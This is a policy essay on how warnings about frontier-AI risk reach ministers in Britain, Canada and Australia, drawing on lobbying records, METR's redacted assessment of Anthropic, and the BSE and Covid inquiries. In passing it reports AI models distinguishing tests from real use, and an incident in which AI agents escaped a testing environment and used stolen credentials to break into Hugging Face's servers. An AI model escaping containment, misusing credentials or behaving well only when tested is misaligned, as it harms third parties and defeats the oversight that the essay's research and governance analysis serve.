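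Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic in April 2026, a week after the company announced that Mythos was too risky for public release. He called that decision responsible (Global News, *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’*, 2026). Canada did not yet have access to the model, so apart from the British institute's tests, his information about what it could do came mainly from Anthropic.

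Hiring gives a department knowledge it can use every day, though recruits may still have to keep their old employer's secrets. A secondment, in which a company lends an employee for a fixed period, creates a sharper conflict of interest because the person expects to go back. People also leave government for companies. Black, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy* that most of Google's in-house lobbyists in Canada used to work in government. Canada bars former members of parliament and senior officials from lobbying for five years, but mid-ranking officials, who often know best how an issue moves through a department, do not face the same limits.

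Scientists whom a minister won't meet can instead give evidence to a parliamentary committee, which chooses its own witnesses and normally puts their evidence on the public record. Getting the minister to attend can be harder. When Solomon appeared before the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee, a member remarked that it had taken ten requests, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. In London in July, Narayan and two other ministers answered the Business and Trade Committee's questions about AI and the workforce (*Oral evidence*, 2026). A committee that invites ministers to talk about jobs may learn little about loss of control, although any member can ask about it.

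Campaign groups brief politicians who have no department to advise them. ControlAI, a group based in London, meets British parliamentarians and asks them to back binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By its own count, more than 100 had signed up by December 2025. That is a lot for a technical subject, but signing commits a politician to little, and the government controls most of the time available for new laws. The total also doesn't show how many would have signed without a briefing. A group could test the effect of its briefings by giving them to a randomly chosen half of a list of politicians some months before the other half, then comparing the questions each half asked in parliament in the meantime.

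The press is the fastest route, and it simplifies the most. The Associated Press covered METR's assessment of Anthropic on the day it appeared. According to the summary of Scripps News' version, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. But METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and its staff would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

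### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent in AI to the scientific assessments that governments use for climate change. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit called for it, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. According to IISD, a Canadian think tank, the report's secretariat is part of AISI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

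More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore object through its panel member but cannot require a change.

Panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* are also expected to share and promote its findings in their own countries, according to the British government's July 2025 notice about the report. Canada nominated Mona Nemer, its Chief Science Advisor. Australia had not nominated anyone when the notice was published, but Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, later took the seat. The Australian government's page on the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues also names four contributors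 from civil society and industry, including Good Ancestors Policy, an AI safety campaign group.

The 2026 edition reports that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In Ottawa, Nemer could tell ministers this herself, or an official in Solomon's department could include it in a submission. In Canberra, Zhu could brief the industry department. The route to ministers is shortest in London, where the secretariat is based in the institute that already advises them on testing. On 4 November 2025, three months before the report was published, Narayan also met Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, to discuss it.

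The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so however the finding reaches government, somebody has to add what the minister should do about it. An official might conclude that the government should run tests that are harder for models to recognise, or that it should rely less on tests. Those are very different policies, and the minister could easily mistake either for the view of a hundred scientists.

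The authors also cannot assess what they have not seen. If a company has found that its newest model behaves well only when it detects a test, and has kept the result private, the report will not cover it, however independent its authors are.

### Who met the AI minister

British departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations every quarter. The table below counts Narayan's 80 entries in the list from DSIT (2026) by subject. They cover October to December 2025, his first full quarter as junior minister for AI. The categories follow the wording in the "purpose" column, and an entry that mentions two subjects counts under both.

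| Purpose mentions | Entries |
|---|---|
| The AI "ecosystem" | 21 |
| AI infrastructure | 14 |
| Online safety | 9 |
| UK sovereign AI investments | 5 |
| AI safety | 3 |
| None of these | 30 |

The three entries on AI safety involved Mila, Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit known for a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Companies and investors account for roughly two-thirds of all 80 entries. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, has 34 entries for the same quarter. Three of these are about AI and copyright, including one with Elton John, and none mentions AI safety.

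The 4% figure does not show how much of his time Narayan spent on the subject, because the list leaves out meetings with his own officials. A weekly briefing from AISI, for example, would not appear. The list also describes each meeting in only a few words, which may not cover everything discussed. OpenAI came to discuss "AI Regulation and AI Infrastructure", and two academics came twice to discuss frontier AI research. Any of those conversations could have turned to safety. A few entries do not name an organisation.

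Narayan's published meetings for that quarter do not include Anthropic, but DSIT's *Ministers' Hospitality* (2025) shows that Anthropic and the polling company Focaldata gave him dinner on 6 November. Phone calls, messages and chance conversations may leave no public trace. It is also unclear which meetings with political staff are covered. DSIT's *Special advisers' gifts, hospitality and meetings, April to June 2025* refers only to meetings with senior media figures, while the department's general description of the series also mentions senior executives and other outside parties. Officials' meetings are listed in a separate return, in which UKTN (2025) found at least eight with Google in the last quarter of 2024, more than with any other company.

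The lists appear about three months after each quarter ends. In September 2026, the latest list in DSIT's *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings with external organisations* ran only to March, so it did not cover Narayan's time in cabinet.

In Canada, the duty to report falls on lobbyists, who must file a monthly report of each "oral and arranged" communication with a minister or other senior office holder, according to the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Recent Monthly Communication Reports*. Lobbied Canada's *Evan Solomon*, a page on an unofficial site that copies the register, listed 127 communications with Solomon in the year to August 2026. Photonic, a quantum computing company, had the most with seven, followed by the Canadian Medical Association with six and Mila with five. Cohere, Canada's best-known AI developer, had three. The ten organisations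 that the site names account for 39 of the 127, so no single organisation had a large share.

Anthropic is not among those ten, although Solomon told the Senate of Canada that he had met its senior leadership. It may simply have had fewer recorded contacts. Lobbyists don't have to report emails and letters, and Nancy Bélanger, the lobbying commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that she saw little reason for this exemption, in evidence reproduced by openparliament.ca. The register also lists very broad subjects. One Mila entry covers both safe and responsible AI and the renewal of funding for Canada's AI strategy, so a reader can't tell which took up the meeting.

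Comparisons over time are also risky. Bélanger changed how she interprets the number of hours employees can lobby before their company has to register. Corporate registrations then rose by more than 70% (Penrose, 2026, *Corporate employee lobbying up more than 70% after changes to registration requirements*). Much of the increase is probably existing lobbying that previously went unregistered.

Australia's federal register lists lobbying firms and their clients but not their meetings. Federal ministers do not routinely publish their diaries either, so no similar count is possible for Tim Ayres.

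### What companies keep back

METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can see a lot that may not reach the public. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In return for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

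The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to put it together. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they can't see it. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that redactions had made no important difference to its conclusions, except where noted. That exercise was about AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside the companies, a subject that reveals less to competitors than the speed of research does.

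Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could accelerate other developers. If so, publishing them would worsen the problem METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider cannot tell which reason mattered more. Letting a government institute read the full version in confidence would largely avoid this difficulty, because a minister would get a second opinion without competitors seeing the details.

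Companies can also influence a message through its wording. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both phrases describe 1.97 accurately, but an official skimming for risks would probably stop at "roughly two" and skip "less than two".

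Company staff are the other source of inside knowledge. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The background to the firings was an incident OpenAI had revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate.

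*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

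Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared, which OpenAI considers sensitive. OpenAI has a fair general point, because companies would stop admitting evaluators if staff ignored the rules on what to show them. But the researchers fear that colleagues will now speak less freely, and that could happen whoever is right. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow may tell an evaluator less. Any minister who relies on METR's findings then gets a less complete account, and neither the minister nor METR can tell what is missing.

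### Have companies captured the advice?

Black and colleagues argue that large technology companies have gained far too much control over Canadian policy. They describe consultations on the country's failed AI bill that put industry first, with companies pressing for voluntary and flexible rules. The bill would have given oversight of AI to the ministry responsible for economic development. They think lobbying works especially well on poorly understood technologies such as AI, because companies can use gaps in officials' knowledge to frame the debate. This is consistent with what is known about departments' technical capacity.

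They give better evidence of how much companies lobby than of whether the lobbying works. They report that AI companies spent US$150 million in 2025 on lobbying against regulation in the United States, then infer that Canada is "surely" under similar pressure. It may well be, but the American figure does not establish that. One of their own cases is also evidence against capture. Google and Meta lobbied hard against a law making them pay for news, and parliament passed it anyway. Google then negotiated a cap of C$100 million a year and Meta blocked news on its Canadian platforms, which they would not have needed to do if they had captured the government.

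Companies could also reply that ministers have to talk to them because nobody else knows what the next model will do. That justifies the meetings, but ministers still need a way to check what companies tell them. The UK has a partial check. Narayan told the House of Commons in May 2026 that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). Canada and Australia have much less to check a company's account against.

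### Has the AI safety community had too much influence?

Other critics think governments have listened too much to a small, well-funded community that worries about AI causing a catastrophe. Much of its money comes from a few technology fortunes, chiefly that of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They complain that this money pays for the researchers, the campaign groups and the training of future officials, so ministers hear one view from several apparently separate sources, while discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs get less attention. Some critics add that strict rules for frontier models would favour the largest developers, because small competitors could not afford to comply.

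There is evidence of close links between outside experts and governments. Jade Leung co-founded a research centre on AI governance before she advised two prime ministers. Bengio chairs the report that governments treat as neutral science, warns publicly about catastrophic risk, and has C$150 million from the Canadian government for his own safety research. These facts show access, and in Bengio's case an interest that ministers should know about, but not that the advice was wrong. Most people who study a danger professionally think it deserves attention, so a government that excluded them all would have few experts to consult.

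Narayan's meetings offer some support for the community's defenders. Online safety, which is mostly about harm to people now, has three times as many entries as AI safety, and AI infrastructure has more than either. However, a list of outside meetings is a poor measure of the community's influence, because its main success may have been getting its members hired.

Anthropic is open to both criticisms because it sells AI models and also warns about them. Its chief executive called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, according to Brinsa. Critics could cite the company's dinner with Narayan as either corporate lobbying or alarmism, and the published record would not contradict either claim because it does not give the dinner's subject.

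Influence from safety campaigners and influence from companies would lead to different government decisions only where a company's interests conflict with the safety argument, as they do over access to the evidence that Anthropic redacted. A government influenced by campaigners would want the legal power to demand that evidence, while one influenced by companies would leave disclosure voluntary. None of the three countries' safety institutes has that power. This is evidence against the idea that campaigners control policy, though a cautious government that had listened to neither side might have made the same choice.

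## Where technical warnings are lost or changed

Even if a government could legally demand a company's evidence, that evidence would still have to get from the officials who received it to the minister. A filter is any step at which people drop, delay, weaken or recast a warning before the minister sees it. None of the five filters below requires bad intentions, and any of them can be caused by political staff or by ordinary officials doing their jobs.

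| Filter | What happens to the warning | Trace in the record | What a deliberate decision would leave instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and timing | It arrives while the minister is busy with something else | A date of receipt and no reply, or repeated postponements | A note that the minister will wait, with a date or a condition |
| Lost uncertainty | Shorter versions omit the range and the caveats | A range in the annex, a single figure in the summary | A reason for relying on one end of the range |
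| Recasting | A department turns it into a kind of problem it already handles | "Loss of control" in the scientists' draft, "security" or "public trust" in the final one | A statement that the minister considered both problems and put one first |
| Secrecy | People who have to agree cannot see the evidence | Redactions, short distribution lists, references to papers held elsewhere | An objection from someone who had read the evidence |
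| Clearance | Authors give up wording to get other departments' agreement | Tracked changes and emails between officials | Minutes of ministers hearing the dispute and settling it |

All three countries normally keep cabinet papers closed for 20 years, so outsiders can rarely look for these traces. Public inquiries can get the papers much sooner.

### How the filters work

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in 1984 that governments take up an issue when three "streams" meet: people recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the politics favour action. He called this short period a policy window. Suppose the analyst's submission on testing AI models reaches the private office in Budget week. The office postpones it week after week, and the window closes as attention moves away from the cyberattack that prompted it.

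Policy windows can open quickly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, though other events may have contributed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the history of other industries to argue that early windows are especially important, and cites oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data during such windows. It does not suggest that AI companies have the same motives. Kingdon's theory is more useful for explaining the past than for deciding when an official should send a paper, because it's hard to be sure a window is open until a proposal gets through.

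Uncertainty gets lost because caveats take up space and rarely change the recommendation, so they seem the safest thing to cut. But caveats can be short. A House of Lords Library briefing says in one sentence that experts have identified theoretical routes to loss of control, and that its likelihood and severity are uncertain. However, "uncertain" could mean anything from one chance in three to one in a million, so a reader still can't tell how worried to be.

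A recast warning is harder to spot because every sentence in it may be true. A department responsible for growth may treat misalignment as a reason why businesses hesitate to adopt AI, while one responsible for security may treat it as something hostile states could exploit. In February 2026 a British member of parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, would include scenarios for loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 register already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The register uses "chronic" for slow, long-term problems rather than emergencies. That category suits the effect of AI on jobs much better than a system that escapes human control within days. Officials' working papers would show whether they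 considered this and decided that the evidence did not support an emergency scenario, or put everything about AI under one heading because it already existed.

Kanishka Narayan, then the junior AI minister, answered a related question about how departments were preparing together. He said, as Parallel Parliament also records, that many experts took loss of control seriously and that the AI Security Institute was researching it. So the warning had reached him still described as loss of control. It had reached Peter Kyle in the same form when he was technology secretary. *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, a campaigner's account, says that the government talked mainly about growth and public services, but that Kyle had called losing control of AI "catastrophic". The government's emphasis therefore looks more like a choice of priorities than a sign that the warning was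 lost or changed before it reached ministers.

Secrecy does most harm when several ministers have to agree. Suppose the institute shows the technology secretary a classified result on biological weapons. In the write-round, the other ministers see a proposal that will cost money and one line saying that the evidence is available on request. They can ask to read it, but their own advisers may lack the clearance to help them judge it. If the finance minister objects without reading the evidence, the warning has been lost, although the minutes might look the same as if the minister had read it and still objected. Bengio and colleagues note that several jurisdictions now have rules on transparency and incident reporting for AI, which may help, but are too new for anyone to know.

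Clearance helps to stop bad proposals. In Britain, for example, the Treasury has to approve novel or contentious spending, and its officials catch many bad ideas. But clearance can also weaken warnings, because authors bargain to get agreement. A team that needs agreement by Friday will change "could cause mass casualties" to "could cause significant harm" if that satisfies the last department holding out. Repeated reviews also make it more likely that a caveat will be lost. If each of six reviewers has a 10% chance of removing it, and they act independently, it survives with a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Australia partly addresses these problems by sending departments' comments to cabinet with the submission, so ministers can see some of the disagreements that officials elsewhere might have settled by email.

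### Experiments on how people in government use evidence

Officials may cut caveats partly because their readers make little use of them. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of invented programme evaluations that varied at random in 15 features, such as cost, sample size and political support. The employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2. Favourable rather than unfavourable politics added 8.9 points. The employees also rated the methods as sounder when the effect was large, though the methods were no better.

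If ministers' officials read the way the study's participants did, a claim that AI has doubled the pace of research at a leading company will impress them whether it comes from METR, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, or from a blog post. However, fewer than 1% of the people invited to the study took part, and only 2.5% of participants held elected office.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested something more precise, which is how far people change their minds. Statisticians have a rule for this:

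new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

Here k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study result. An official who thinks AI has sped up research by a factor of 1.2 and then reads an estimate of 2.0 should move to 1.6 if k is 0.5. A wider range around the new estimate makes k smaller, so the official should move less.

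Vivalt and Coville's 400 participants were policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, nearly all recruited through two development banks. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, saw two invented study results, then estimated the probabilities again. In the broader samples, k, which measures how far people moved their estimates towards the results, was about 0.17 higher when the results were better than expected than when they were worse. The gap was smaller and not significant among people whose k lay between 0 and 1, as it should. Vivalt and Coville also report that people paid too little attention to confidence intervals, but this was significant in only one of three tests. In their simulation, someone with both biases who read six studies would overestimate the effect by about 9%, and their range of likely values would be about a third too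 narrow.

This bias would presumably lead officials to underreact to warnings about AI, because they are bad news, but people may treat a danger differently from a disappointing school programme. Participants also responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. Officials could therefore include the sample size when they report test results, for example by writing that a model broke the rules in 12 of 40 attempts. This would not help with forecasts of loss of control, which have no sample.

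Officials can also give too little weight to the size of a risk. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees for the most they would pay for various hypothetical programmes. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* gives the sample as 192 people from 22 agencies. Toma and Bell measured impact in person-years, based on how many people a programme reached, what kind of outcome it affected and how long the effect lasted. The elasticity was 0.33, so participants would pay only about 3% more for a programme with 10% more impact. If that held for very large differences, an impact a thousand times bigger would get about ten times the weight. Nobody has tested this at that scale, but it would be a serious problem for warnings about AI, because the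 case for acting on loss of control rests on how bad the worst outcome would be.

Showing two programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, and calculating the yearly cost per person affected raised it by 0.20. An official could similarly list loss of control beside a pandemic or a major flood, although its probability would be far less certain than theirs.

People also misread evidence that conflicts with their politics. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and DFID, then Britain's aid department. Some saw a table of results for a skin cream, and 65% of them drew the right conclusion. Others saw the same numbers labelled as the effects of a minimum wage on the poor, and only 45% did. Staff were wrong more often when the right answer went against their views on inequality.

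The same staff were also sensitive to wording. They chose between a treatment with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When the question gave the number of people who would be saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% when it gave the number who would die. In a follow-up, 39 pairs of DFID economists discussed the questions together. Their accuracy on the table improved by 12%, though some of that may have come from practice. Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording. A submission on AI could describe a pause in training as protecting the public or as losing a year of growth, and the official who picks the phrase may influence the decision without meaning to.

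Elected politicians are no better at reading evidence that contradicts their views. In a 2014 test, 954 Danish city councillors compared user satisfaction with two suppliers of a public service. When the suppliers had neutral names, about three-quarters of the councillors identified the better one. When the suppliers were labelled "public" and "private", the estimated share was 84–98% for councillors whose views the figures supported most strongly, and 38–61% for those whose views they contradicted most. In another test, increasing the evidence from one set of figures to five widened the gap between the two camps, from 28 points to 50 when the private supplier was better. For AI, this bias should be strongest on subjects that have become partisan. Regulation often is, but few politicians yet have a party line on whether models can recognise when they are being tested, which is a reason to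 brief them early.

Brazil provides the best evidence that information can change policy. In an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a convention, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) invited a random group to a 45-minute talk on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of control-group towns were using such letters. Attending the talk raised that share by 10 percentage points, but only 38% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised it by roughly 4 points. In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, they found little sign of motivated reasoning, although about a quarter of the participants did not change their estimates at all.

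The mayors heard the research directly rather than through summaries, and most had the power to act on it. The letters were also cheap and easy to introduce. Mandatory testing of frontier AI is neither, so a similar talk to ministers would probably have an effect far smaller than 10 points. The result is still evidence that politicians don't simply ignore research, and it supports having researchers speak to them in person.

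### What policymakers think about AI risk

None of these experiments was about AI. The closest is Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). They emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices on behalf of a think tank and counted who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Stories drew as much engagement as expert information. Clicks and sign-ups measure attention rather than understanding, but the result suggests that scientists who want to be heard should describe an incident as well as a test score.

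*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) is a more recent survey of people in US national security. A third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Sixty-one per cent thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the highest level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. According to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals. They answered between April and mid-July 2026, before the Hugging Face incident became public. The sample was small and not random, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, helped pay for the survey.

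If the survey is roughly right, many senior Americans have heard the warning about loss of control and believe it. The institute also found strong support for mandatory rules in the anonymous answers, but noted that this had led to few public calls for them. A warning can apparently reach a senior official and go no further because the official keeps quiet. Respondents also complained that they had no independent way to check what companies told them. No comparable survey covers ministers or officials in Britain, Canada or Australia.

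### BSE: the caveat that disappeared

British government vets identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in late 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle, and nobody knew then whether people could catch it from beef. A public inquiry into the government's response, led by Lord Phillips, examined the internal papers and reported in October 2000.

For much of early 1987, Britain's agriculture ministry restricted what its vets could publish about BSE, which made it harder to learn from outside vets and researchers. The ministry did not ask the Department of Health for advice until March 1988. Ministers then appointed a small group of scientists under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. In February 1989 the group concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this was wrong.

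Ministers and officials stopped quoting the second half of that sentence. For years they cited the Southwood report as if scientists had shown that beef was safe, when the group had offered a provisional judgement based on very little evidence. This is a clear example of the filter of lost uncertainty. In 1989 the government went further than Southwood had recommended and banned the riskiest cattle organs from human food, but slaughterhouses and inspectors applied the ban less strictly because these assurances had helped convince so many people that the danger was only theoretical. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

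Phillips rejected the cruder version of recasting. He found that the agriculture ministry had not favoured producers over consumers, even though it looked after farmers as well as food safety. He also found that the government had not lied. It kept reassuring people because it believed the risk was remote and worried that the public would overreact. Slow procedures also caused unacceptable delays, which fits the clearance filter.

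A minister responsible for AI could easily repeat the Southwood mistake by leaving out a qualification. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that current systems could not cause loss of control. Without the word "current", their judgement would seem to cover future systems too, which is a reassurance they did not give.

### Covid-19: filtered before, heard during

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry under Heather Hallett reported on preparations in July 2024 and on political decisions in November 2025. Before the pandemic, British planners had prepared mainly for influenza. The 2017 National Risk Register put the death toll from a new infectious disease other than flu at up to 100 people in the country. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. Planners had warnings about coronaviruses from outbreaks in Asia and the Middle East, but they assumed that plans for flu would be enough. The warnings were recast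 in the same register that now lists AI as a chronic risk.

Planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union also took staff away from the follow-up to a 2016 exercise, which had shown that Britain could not cope with a severe flu pandemic. Hallett's inquiry found that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough, and that advisers suffered from groupthink. In early 2020, misleading assurances that Britain was well prepared helped to delay action. The inquiry concluded from modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

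The inquiry thought that SAGE, the scientific group advising the government, had produced good work very fast. The work was less useful than it could have been because ministers never told SAGE clearly what they wanted to achieve. Scientists who don't know whether the aim is to stop a disease or slow it down cannot say which measures are enough. An AI safety institute would have the same difficulty if the government had never said how much risk it would accept.

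In September 2020, by contrast, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, knew the scientific advice and did not follow it. SAGE met on 21 September and put a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", at the top of a list of measures for the government to consider at once. Johnson chose milder restrictions because of the harm a lockdown would do to the economy and to people's lives, and a better summary or faster clearance would not have changed his decision. A second national lockdown began in England on 5 November.

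Clearance can also protect scientific advice. In August 2020 the Treasury subsidised restaurant meals to help the hospitality trade. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that nobody had consulted the scientists beforehand. A slower process that included them would at least have made ministers aware of the risk of infection.

Both cases involve warnings that turned out to be justified, so every caveat that officials dropped looks like a mistake. Governments rarely hold inquiries into warnings of disasters that did not happen. In July 2009 British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths from swine flu, but fewer than 500 people died. The two inquiries therefore show how warnings get lost, but not how often ministers would be right to act on them.

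### Would publishing the advice have helped?

Phillips thought that advisory committees should publish their advice with their reasons, and that openness about uncertainty earns public trust. But his own evidence shows that publication does not always preserve a warning, since the one in the Southwood report was public from the start and was still forgotten. Publication might have made more difference in 1987, when it could have let outside vets look for cases sooner.

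SAGE's minutes are a better test of what publication achieves. The government began publishing them regularly only at the end of May 2020, more than two months after the first lockdown began, so outside scientists could not check the group's assumptions during the most important weeks. The minutes of 21 September, published on 12 October, showed the public that Johnson had received the proposal for a circuit breaker, a short lockdown, and had not adopted it. Their publication did not bring one about. Publishing advice is a very good way to find out whether ministers rejected a warning or never heard it.

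The usual objection to publishing advice is that advisers become more guarded when they expect to see their words in a newspaper. They may leave out the most worrying possibility, or mention it only in conversation, which leaves the minister with a worse paper and historians with no record of the warning. Freedom of information laws in all three countries let governments withhold policy advice, partly for this reason. The effect is hard to measure because unwritten advice leaves no record, and British tribunals have often been sceptical when departments assert it without specific evidence. New Zealand's government has continued to function while publishing most cabinet papers within 30 working days of a decision since 2019. But ministers present those papers to their colleagues, so this is weak evidence of what officials would write to a minister in private.

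Publishing AI assessments raises two further problems. Details of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone who wants one, and companies that voluntarily give the institute access might stop if the results kept becoming public. Both are reasons to withhold particular facts, but not whole assessments.

A sensible compromise is to publish the technical assessment and keep the policy advice private. The scientists would state what they found, how sure they are and what evidence would change their minds, while officials would advise the minister in confidence on what to do. Anyone could then compare the assessment with the minister's speeches and see whether a caveat was missing or loss of control had been recast as a question of public trust. Publication would not give the minister more time to read. It might also make the scientists guarded instead of the officials, although the published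 letter from AISI's directors in November 2026 shows that this is not inevitable.

Publishing assessments of frontier models after a year would reduce the pressure on everyone. A year-old assessment is nearly useless as a guide to current models, but it would still show what ministers knew when they made their decisions.

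## The United Kingdom from the 2023 summit to the 2026 reorganisation

Speeches, press releases and lists of meetings show fairly clearly who warned the British prime minister about AI risk in 2023, but less clearly why Labour never delivered the AI law it promised in 2024.

### How the warning reached Rishi Sunak

Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 7 February 2023 out of parts of the business and culture departments (DSIT, 2026). Seven weeks later the department published a white paper on AI, in which it asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles and proposed no new law for the time being. The paper mentioned the risk of an AI catastrophe only in passing. By the end of October, however, Sunak had given a speech about people losing control of AI.

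Little of that change seems to have started in the department. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued in 2023 that people in the industry had privately warned of major risks, while the government had failed to anticipate the technology's progress through its own channels. Muffett (2025) quotes the passage in *How not to build an AI Institute* and adds that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, spent 2023 on the defensive.

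On 24 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak directly in Downing Street, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. Henry de Zoete, his AI adviser, led the preparations.

In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models, meant to give Britain its own expertise in them and help public services use them. In June Sunak put Ian Hogarth in charge of it. Hogarth, an investor who now chairs the institute, had published an essay in the Financial Times that April arguing that companies should slow down the race to build what he called "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce concentrated on safety research, and in September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth reported to Sunak and the technology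 secretary, and Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ sat on his advisory board.

In his speech on 26 October, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody should lose sleep over this yet. So the warning had reached him with its caveats. He said the government would not rush to regulate something it did not fully understand, and announced an AI safety institute to help it learn more.

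The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the same time.

This route was fast because Sunak was interested and the people briefing him needed nobody's approval. Many of them also built AI or invested in it, and he had few officials who could check what they told him. The institute was partly a remedy for that, and it survived his defeat in the July 2024 election because it had staff and a budget inside a department.

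### Labour's promised law

Labour had meanwhile promised the law that Sunak had put off. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then in opposition, said that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share test data with it, carry out safety tests and say whether they planned to develop systems above a certain capability. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, cites this statement and the party's manifesto, which pledged binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024, which listed the new government's planned laws, repeated the idea of requirements but gave no detail. Its briefing notes gave none either, according to Bird & Bird.

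On 26 July 2024 Kyle, now technology secretary, said the government remained committed to AI legislation, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025). That November he told a Financial Times conference to expect it within a year. The law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

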